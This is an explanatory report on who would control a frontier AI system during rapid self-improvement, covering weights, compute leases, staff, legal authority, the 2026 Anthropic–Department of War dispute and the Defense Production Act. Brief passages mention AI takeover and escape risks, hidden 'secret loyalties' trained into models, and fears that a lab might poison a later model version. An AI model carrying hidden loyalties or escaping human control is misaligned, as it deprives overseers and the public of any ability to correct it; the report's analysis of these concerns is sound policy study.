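# Who would control a frontier AI system during rapid self-improvement: labs, states or militaries

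## What does it mean to control a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the software and computers that run it. A few companies, usually called labs, train these systems. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs often overtake one another, but many people who study the field expect that to change if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because one system could then pull far ahead of the rest. They disagree about who would control it: the company that built it, the government of the country where it operates, that country's military, or a few people inside one of these.

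Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A mild form of this loop already runs inside the labs. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay from early 2026, jhallard, a former member of a lab's technical staff, wrote that most of the daily work there is software development. A better coding model makes the programmers faster, so they build better research tools, and the next model arrives sooner and is better still at programming. jhallard thought this was well short of recursive self-improvement. The labs intend to go further. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for selling its shares to the public. After a close reading of it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan.

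An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI abilities grow much faster than human researchers alone could manage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI workers grew roughly 25-fold a year, because a given stock of chips could run about ten times as many each year and the stock of chips for running them grew about two and a half times. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of the world's research. But if AI came to contribute as much as all human researchers together, a year later it would contribute about 25 times as much as they did. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into less than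 ten years, with slower gains wherever research has to wait for physical experiments. This extrapolates trends that could flatten, and power supply and chip production both limit how far training can grow.

At that speed, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, and human decisions would not speed up to match. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the paper notes, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The dangers it lists include a takeover by the people who control the most advanced AI, which is separate from the danger that the AI escapes everyone's control.

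### The parts of control

Controlling such a system takes several things, and at present no single party holds them all.

Control of a frontier AI system starts with its weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model independently. The lab holds the weights, but they are a file, so a thief or a government could take a copy and the lab would still have its own. When customers use a model over the internet, they send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on what Rozenshtein calls Anthropic's servers. Anthropic rents most of those servers.

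Control also involves compute, the chips and power needed to train and run AI. Cloud companies, which rent out computers in large data centres, own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a reference work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The other leading labs belong to larger companies and use their parent companies' computers.

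| Lab | Whose data centres it uses in 2026 | What the owner is to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Outside suppliers |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave | Outside suppliers, some of them also rivals and investors |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with some capacity rented elsewhere | Parent company |
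| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Parent company |

The largest AI data centers draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts, and a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, second, at 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns the chips in New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

A company that rents computing to a lab has some say over it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, compete with it, invest in it and buy its products, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX has more direct power over Anthropic because either side can end their agreements on 90 days' notice, the first of them from January 2027, according to Cape Fear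 Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. The cloud companies also sell access to the labs' models, on machines that the lab may not operate and may be unable to switch to research. Working copies of the weights can therefore sit on computers that another company runs.

Both labs are looking for more secure arrangements, though these too are leases. Since about the end of September 2026, Anthropic has been signing contracts for its own data centres, but Forlini notes that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026). The campus's capacity is about five times the power that all of OpenAI's computing used at the end of 2025.

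Companies that rent out computing power depend in turn on chip suppliers. Nvidia is the largest, but Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on all three kinds, which leaves it less exposed to any one supplier. A supplier can send new chips to a different customer, but it has little claim on chips already installed in a customer's data center. Orders take months or years to fill, so a lab making very fast progress would be working largely with the chips it already had.

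The third part is the staff and what they know. jhallard thinks a handful of researchers separate a frontier lab from an average one. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. The lab cannot stop them from moving to a rival, because California does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

Control also depends on the training that determines whom the model obeys. A lab trains its models to follow some instructions and refuse others, and this behaviour is stored in the weights, so every copy has it. In an invented case from jhallard, the US defence department gets access to Anthropic's newest model under a contract without the company's usual restrictions, then finds that the model refuses requests it associates with automated killing or domestic surveillance. Removing such refusals requires further training by people who know how to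 do it without damaging the model. For now, the lab, or whoever inside it carries out the training, decides what goes into it. Some researchers therefore worry about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

The last form of control is the legal right to give orders. Inside a company, this right runs from shareholders to directors to executives, but Anthropic's chain is unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and which generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other questions. Mowshowitz reads this as leaving the founders largely in charge as long as enough of them stay, with the power to overrule the trust if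 the employees side with them. At Google DeepMind, the chain leads up to Google.

Governments are outside these chains but can impose legal obligations on everyone in them. The United States matters most because the leading labs are American and because it has more large AI data centres than any other country, including 15 in Texas by Epoch AI's count. It can give orders to the lab, the data centre's owner and the chip supplier. Its military directly controls surprisingly little. It is a customer that uses models under contract, and in February 2026 the Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, had a public dispute with Anthropic over the contract terms.

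### The power to use and the power to stop

People use "control" to mean both the power to use a system and the power to stop it, so the two are easy to confuse. Using a system means running it and directing its work. Stopping it means halting the system or its development, which someone may be able to do without being able to run it.

Using a frontier AI system requires all of the following: a copy of the weights, enough compute, people who can operate it, and a model that will do as its new owner asks. Stopping it only requires removing one thing it needs, so far more people can stop a system than can use one. A landlord could stop a tenant's model by ending a lease, and an engineer at a power company could stop it by opening a switch, but neither would gain the ability to run it.

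A government may be able to shut down a frontier AI system without being able to run it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone worldwide. The order did not give the government the models' weights or anyone who could run them.

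The order also had a gap that matters for self-improvement. As Anthropic described it, the letter covered foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, but did not forbid American staff to keep using the models inside the company, where the self-improvement research takes place. A government can therefore take a model off the market without stopping that research, though losing the foreign researchers might slow it. To stop an intelligence explosion, the government would also have to halt the internal work at every site where the lab had chips and a copy of the weights.

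Running today's model is much easier than producing next year's. jhallard calls access to an existing model a "depreciating asset" for a government, and guesses that the model would fall behind the frontier within three months. If progress were much faster, a captured copy would fall behind sooner. Anyone who wanted to keep control of the leading system through such a period would need the whole research operation, including its staff for as long as people still did the essential work.

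The power to stop an AI system can still bring some power to use it. A government that could shut a lab down is in a good position to ask for a board seat or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the lab may agree rather than risk a shutdown.

### Soldiers in a data centre

If soldiers occupied OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, they would seize a site whose control is already split among three companies. Oracle owns the chips, another company operates the facility, and OpenAI uses the machines. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the site's size in November 2026 as eight buildings drawing 824 megawatts, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, the industry's usual unit of comparison.

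The soldiers can halt every chip at the Abilene campus almost at once by shutting off both its gas-fired power plant and its large substation. This would not stop OpenAI, which was already using about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, when only two of the eight Abilene buildings were running. If the company has kept that older capacity, Abilene is at most about a third of its total, and OpenAI could carry on elsewhere with its own copies of the weights.

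Using what the soldiers have captured is much harder. They hold a great deal of compute, which will keep working as long as the gas supply continues and the cooling technicians come to work. They may also hold weights, since any model running at the site has to be loaded onto its machines. Whether they can read them depends on how well OpenAI encrypted the files and whether its engineers, working remotely, withdrew the keys or wiped the machines in time. The researchers are not in the building. jhallard thinks another lab could put a seized data centre to work within weeks, but only if it had the skill to get the machines running, and the soldiers would need such a lab's help. Any model they started would still have the training OpenAI gave it, including its training to refuse some requests.

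Whether soldiers holding the buildings have the legal right to give orders depends on whose authority they act under. American troops acting under a lawful order could be backed by officials with the power to require Oracle, the operator and perhaps OpenAI's own staff to cooperate. Nobody would be obliged to help a foreign raiding party or a mutinous unit that held the same buildings.

People can take control of a frontier system, or keep it from others, in three ways: by force, by law, or by exploiting its physical vulnerability. Armed people can seize or defend buildings, machines and staff. Orders, contracts and penalties can bind the lab, its suppliers and its employees. An attacker who can't occupy a data centre can still disable it by damaging its chips, power or cooling.

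## Why do many expect the state to take control?

Many people who expect AI to become extremely powerful think that no government would leave it in a company's hands. Governments have armies, police and courts, which labs lack. But people who make this prediction often conflate whether a state could take control, whether it would, and whether it should. A state could take control if it had the means, including the skill to run what it seized. It would do so only if its leaders saw the need in time and chose to act. Whether it should depends on what those leaders would do with the system and who would control it otherwise.

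### The argument from force

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Citizens may own only the weapons the state permits. A private group that could defeat the army would no longer have to obey the law.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson applied this kind of reasoning to AI in his Stratechery essay *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026). The Department of War had just announced that it would cut Anthropic off from defence work because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Thompson began with international law, which he considers empty because no higher authority can enforce it on states. He argued that relations between states depend on who can coerce whom, and that nuclear weapons change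 this, since the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and asked what a government would do about a private company that made such weapons and set the terms of their use.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A state stays in charge only while nobody within its territory can defy it by force.
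2. AI may come to matter as much to military power as nuclear weapons do, or more.
3. A company that held such AI and kept the final say over its use would have power independent of the state.
4. No state that understood this would accept it while it could still prevent it.
5. The company must therefore accept the government's authority, or the government will break it.

Thompson argues that unless Anthropic takes "a subservient position relative to the U.S. government" and lets Congress and the president decide how its AI is used, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

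Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, accepted this argument and took it further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Smith argues that a state that a private militia could defeat would be unable to make laws or protect the public. Many people in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so he thinks a lab that demands full control of it is in effect asking to own one. If a single company had an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies had one each, their heads would rule as warlords, with governments beneath them. Smith expects any state to try to seize control of frontier AI in some way once the technology looks likely to become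 a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks the labs could then only submit or try to overthrow the state.

The same reasoning undercuts a common plan among AI researchers, which is to join the lab they consider most responsible and help it win the race. testdrivenzen argues in *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State* that the winner would then have to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI. That would require power over every government on Earth, and it is hard to see why governments would give a lab that power.

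The arguments so far are about what states would do. Thompson separates these from arguments about what states should do, which rest on different grounds. He agrees with Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, that elected leaders rather than company executives should decide how the military fights. But he calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal", and it would also apply to a dictatorship.

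The argument also gives a government reason to act only once its leaders believe that AI is on course to rival the US military. Thompson says that current models obviously do not rival it, and leaders may not become convinced early enough. Even a government with a strong motive to take control may lack the means.

Breaking the lab would only stop its work, whereas a lab that submitted would keep running and improving its models on the government's terms. A government racing against China would much prefer submission, and a lab that knows this has some room to bargain.

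### How a government might do it

The best-known forecast came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a government AI project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029.

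Aschenbrenner thought the labs could stay privately owned, and that their relationship with the defence department might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies. He expected the government to act after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or after the discovery that Chinese spies were inside the labs. He used the response to Covid as his model for how quickly it would move. In early March 2020 officials were still playing down the danger, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had committed more than a tenth of the year's GDP.

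He called his main claim descriptive, but he spends much of the essay arguing that the project would also be the best choice available. His reasons are that a startup cannot keep its weights from Chinese intelligence and that no chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in existence. A reader can reject those arguments and still accept the forecast.

The frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner forecast arrived roughly on schedule. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. By June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's electronic intelligence agency, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The merger has not followed, as the labs still compete and Anthropic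 is preparing to sell shares to the public. So far the government has gained influence piece by piece, though Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028 and his forecast may still come true.

Some people predict soft nationalization, in which a government gains control of a company through rules, contracts, oversight and pressure, without owning it. They note that Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have built AI into the rest of their businesses. Buying or seizing them would be ruinously expensive, would provoke years of litigation and might end the United States' technical lead. Officials could get most of what they want at lower cost. They could station inspectors in the labs, require a licence for large training runs, or decide which customers may use a model. They could ration computing power, classify research, require security clearances for researchers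 and restrict their travel. They could also demand a seat on the board or a switch that turns a model off.

Most of these measures would let the government stop a system, but contracts for military versions, secure copies on government computers and researchers assigned to state projects would bring the government closer to using one.

Expense and faith in free markets are the kind of obstacles to outright ownership that governments put aside in an emergency. They matter a lot while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry, but they would matter much less to a president who believed that superintelligence was months away.

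The Cairo Review expects control to grow in stages, with outright ownership only as a last resort.

| Stage | What the government gains | The United States in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, reports of incidents, knowledge of large computing sites | Partly in place, mostly through voluntary testing |
| Conditional permission | A say over which models a lab releases and to whom | Emerging, through a voluntary 30-day period of early access and pressure over particular releases |
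| Operational integration | Secret development work, assured access to models, priority for chips and power | Early signs, such as Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA |
| Full nationalization | Ownership of the lab | Not close |

The state could take control faster if a model showed plainly dangerous abilities, officials learned of a major advance too late, the military came to depend on a lab's models, or China made a breakthrough. An intelligence explosion could produce several of these events within weeks, leaving little time for control to shift in stages.

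The state could also gain control through shareholding. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then discussed a 5 per cent stake with Trump and two cabinet members, according to CTV News. Tom's Hardware noted that the other labs had not indicated that they would take part. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders sought 50 per cent of the voting shares of American AI companies.

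A government holding ordinary shares with 5 per cent of the votes would control very little, while one with half the votes could block most decisions. Special rights can matter more than the size of the holding. The administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as the policy analyst Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

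Officials may not need formal power to take control. Two people from an intelligence agency could visit a lab and politely ask to be kept informed, perhaps adding that nobody wants Congress involved. The lab would have good reason to agree, because laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make refusal risky. As the models improved, the visitors could make further requests. Something like this may already be happening. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access to their models and constant consultation about major launches, whether or not any rule requires it.

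Informal state influence over a lab can grow quickly because it needs no legislation. But it depends on what the lab chooses to tell officials and whether they understand it. An official briefed once a month could miss most of a very fast advance.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is the usual model for a state takeover. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

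Scientists started the effort that led to the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that such a weapon was possible and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt's officials set up a committee, but in Aschenbrenner's account they took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his experiments and later ignored a British conclusion that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. This history supports the expectation that a government will act late and then on an enormous scale.

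The Manhattan Project offers much less guidance on taking over a private industry. The nuclear scientists of 1941 had no product on the market and no shareholders. The government paid for the laboratories and factories, and companies such as DuPont built and ran some of them under contract. At the end of the war, the government already owned the bombs, the material in them and the main plants. Frontier AI has private investors and millions of customers, so a government that wanted the labs would have to buy them, bargain with them or seize them.

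The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided for government control of "the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", meaning the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and ended private ownership of that material. It also transferred the atomic weapons programme from the army to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the plants, laboratories and staff on 1 January 1947. A state takeover of AI therefore need not leave the military in charge.

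Congress had time to debate that question. President Truman signed the Act almost a year after Hiroshima, and the commission took over five months later. No other country tested an atomic bomb until 1949. During an intelligence explosion, legislators might have to settle the same question within weeks, or whoever acted first might settle it before they could.

Later laws relaxed the monopoly. Under *42 USC 2061*, the federal government owns the plants that produce bomb material. The exceptions include research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time, and licensed plants. A similar AI law might leave small computing clusters alone and license or take over the largest. It would work better for chips, which inspectors can count and guard as they do uranium, than for model weights, which are easy to copy.

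Boeing's history may be a closer precedent for state control of AI than the atomic bomb's. Aschenbrenner notes that the company built the B-29 bomber for the military, in a programme that cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it learned from military aircraft to make the 707 airliner. Boeing stayed private throughout. Private companies also help make parts for nuclear weapons today, but the government never lets them hold a finished weapon. A lab under similar terms could keep its shareholders and commercial products while the government held its most capable system.

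### Could the government simply buy elsewhere?

In *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional in March 2026, Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration in 2025, defends Anthropic's right to refuse. He concedes that the military probably should not accept limits on policy from a supplier, and that companies probably should not ask for them. But restrictions are normal in defence contracts. For example, a communications company may exclude certain countries from its service, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had agreed to Anthropic's terms.

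Ball argues that if the Department of War no longer liked the contract's terms, it could have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept such terms from their own suppliers. Instead, it threatened the company's existence. He thinks the department was telling every business to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business", and he sees that as an attack on private property itself.

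Ball is mostly arguing about what a government should do, and a state can ignore property rights if it chooses. But his alternative also shows that there are options besides the submission or revolt that Smith describes. While several labs sell comparable models, a government that dislikes one lab's terms can switch to a competitor, as the Department of War did when it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and neither side has to defeat the other. That option would disappear if one lab pulled far ahead of the rest.

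The government also singled out one lab, which is odd if the danger lay in the technology, because OpenAI's models should have worried it about as much as Anthropic's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that Ball links to the Chinese military, had received no such designation. Ball adds that the administration believed AI progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. Officials who thought so are unlikely to have acted from fear of something like a private nuclear weapon. Programmable Mutter, a blog on politics and technology, suggests instead that the administration wanted authority to flow from the top but relied on AI companies to carry out its plans, so it had to discipline a supplier that would not go along.

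Thompson could reply that states fear independence more than capability, and that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the military. Later events partly support him, since by the summer of 2026 the US government had also delayed the release of a new OpenAI model and was no longer pressuring only one defiant company. Even so, the February dispute is better evidence that the government will punish a lab that resists it than that officials had judged AI too powerful for private companies to control.

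### Whether it should

Thierer objects to every version of government control, including small shareholdings. In an essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that officials would choose which companies and uses of AI to favour, and that companies would compete for their approval instead of for customers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it, but Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold over it was too strong to break and helped to abolish it. Thierer also thinks the United States would give up its main advantage over China if it replaced competing companies with central direction.

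Thierer's objection about speech applies to AI more than to steel or aircraft, because a government with a stake in a lab could press it to change what its models tell people about politics. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. In R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, he adds that a lab partly owned by the government might expect taxpayers to rescue it if it failed.

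Views like these also affect what a government would do, because some politically influential people share them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalization while Trump was considering government equity stakes, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). A president who wanted to take over a lab might first have to overcome opposition within his own party.

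Thierer's remedy is competition among many labs, which protects against a single powerful owner as long as the labs remain close in capability. An intelligence explosion could leave one lab without serious rivals. Either executives or officials would then have control, and Aschenbrenner prefers officials. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, while the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". Ball has less faith in those restraints. He warns that government control differs from democratic control, and that the gap between them is growing in the United States. He therefore considers legal limits on the government's use of AI essential, whoever controls the systems.

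Some people support nationalization for reasons unrelated to weapons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. The government would then be acquiring labs whose commercial value had collapsed, and their owners would be glad to sell. Thompson and Smith instead expect a takeover when a lab is at its most valuable and has the most reason to resist.

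## Could a government force a developer to hand over or change its model?

In February 2026 the US government threatened to make Anthropic supply its AI on the military's terms. When the company refused, the government tried to shut it out of defence work instead. An excluded lab still has its model, but a lab ordered to supply one may lose its say over how the model works and who uses it. The litigation that followed concerned only the exclusion, and no court has decided whether the government can make a lab hand over or change a model. Any answer therefore has to rest on the statutes, some older cases, and how the judges in the Anthropic litigation responded when officials invoked national security.

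### The Department of War against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody in the defence department treated those limits as a security risk for two years. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

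The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably on its own. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

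Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers security, and shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that Claude was essential to defence, even though the first treated it as a danger.

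Amodei refused in public on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google are both defence contractors, so the order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on. They thought this came close to a "partial nationalization" of the industry, in which the government seizes the technology or, failing that, destroys the company as a warning to other developers.

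The formal paperwork of 3 March was narrower and relied on a 2010 procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The only publicly reported use of either law before then was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued over one in California and over the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

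In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled against most of them for good on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, which breaches the First Amendment, and had denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that the 2010 law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not apply to Anthropic. The government's conduct badly hurt its case. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. By April, several agencies were working with the company on Mythos.

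Michael had also warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. According to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't reach it, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government then argued instead that the company might poison a later version.

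The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued imply ill intent. The majority disagreed, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. The two judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as merely declining to grant it, so a company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing to enforce a limit the department dislikes would now count as certain to manipulate, though Congress had been worried about deception by "nefarious actors".

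The majority's view has a practical basis. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A military that can't inspect a model has to trust whoever trained it. Thayer (2026) made a similar case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of something so important to operations can't keep control over lawful military uses. That would be a good reason to change suppliers, which Judge Lin agreed the department may do, but it is a weaker reason to treat a limit stated openly in a contract as sabotage.

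Because the two rulings concern different statutes, both can stand. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while the California ruling blocks the wider boycott and most of the ban at other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major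 cases since 2018.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined the threat the day after the ultimatum. The Act grants several powers, some much stronger than others.

| Power | What the president can do with it | How presidents have used it |
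|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Put a government order ahead of a company's other customers | Routinely in defence buying, including software |
| Compelled contracts (Title I) | Make a capable company accept and perform a contract | Rarely in disputed cases, so its limits are unclear |
| Allocation (Title I) | Decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions | To ration metals in the Korean War and redirect medical supplies during Covid |
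| Information (Title VII) | Require companies to report what they are doing | To make labs report on their most powerful models in 2023 |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the government has since withdrawn, used only the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. It required labs to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. After that precedent, a lab would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But the order is weak support for harsher measures, because a company that has to report still decides what it makes and sells. Reporting could be very useful to the government during rapid progress, since officials are unlikely to demand a lab's newest model if they don't know what it can do.

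The allocation power has the broadest wording. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, describes this as the kind of language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He has shown that presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War.

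Under the Act, a company that defies a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. A leading lab could easily pay the fine, but the prospect of prison would matter to its executives. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get.

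When Hegseth made his threat, the Act was due to expire in September 2026. The administration was still using it in late October. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was steering the Act's money to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that it planned to spend more on fuel refining. This suggests that Congress kept the Act in force in some form, but it doesn't prove it, because money the government has already committed can still be spent after a lapse. It also doesn't show that Title I, the part that could be used against a lab, survived with the same wording. If Title I has lapsed, the government would need a new vote in Congress before it could make any of the demands below under the Act.

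The government now uses the Act mostly for subsidies of this kind. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. In June 2026 Trump also invoked it over munitions, which is much closer to its original purpose (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Neither use helps a court much in deciding whether the Act covers the inside of an AI model.

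### Faster access

A demand for faster access would be the easiest to enforce. A priority order would put the government's work ahead of every other customer's, which matters when a lab is short of computing power. The Act protects the company from lawsuits by customers over the delay. Rozenshtein considers the authority to issue such orders well established.

The lab's best defence is in 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), part of the regulation that governs these orders. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. This exception is minor for an ordinary manufacturer, but it could be a large one during an intelligence explosion, because only the lab's own researchers might be using its best model. The lab could then say it doesn't supply that model, and the government would get priority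 only for an older one.

The government could use the allocation power, which covers facilities as well as goods and services, to reserve chips in the cloud companies' data centres for defence work. Those companies could hardly describe computing as a new product, since they already sell it to any customer. The government would get a great deal of compute this way, but it would not get a model to run on it.

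### Access without usage limits

This is what Hegseth wanted in February. The government would argue that Claude without Anthropic's restrictions is the same product under a different contract, with the same weights and abilities. If the restrictions are only terms of sale, the president's power to allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary seems to cover them. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling should encourage the government's lawyers, because the majority took broad words at face value and deferred to the department on security. A judge who treated the DPA the same way would probably side with the government.

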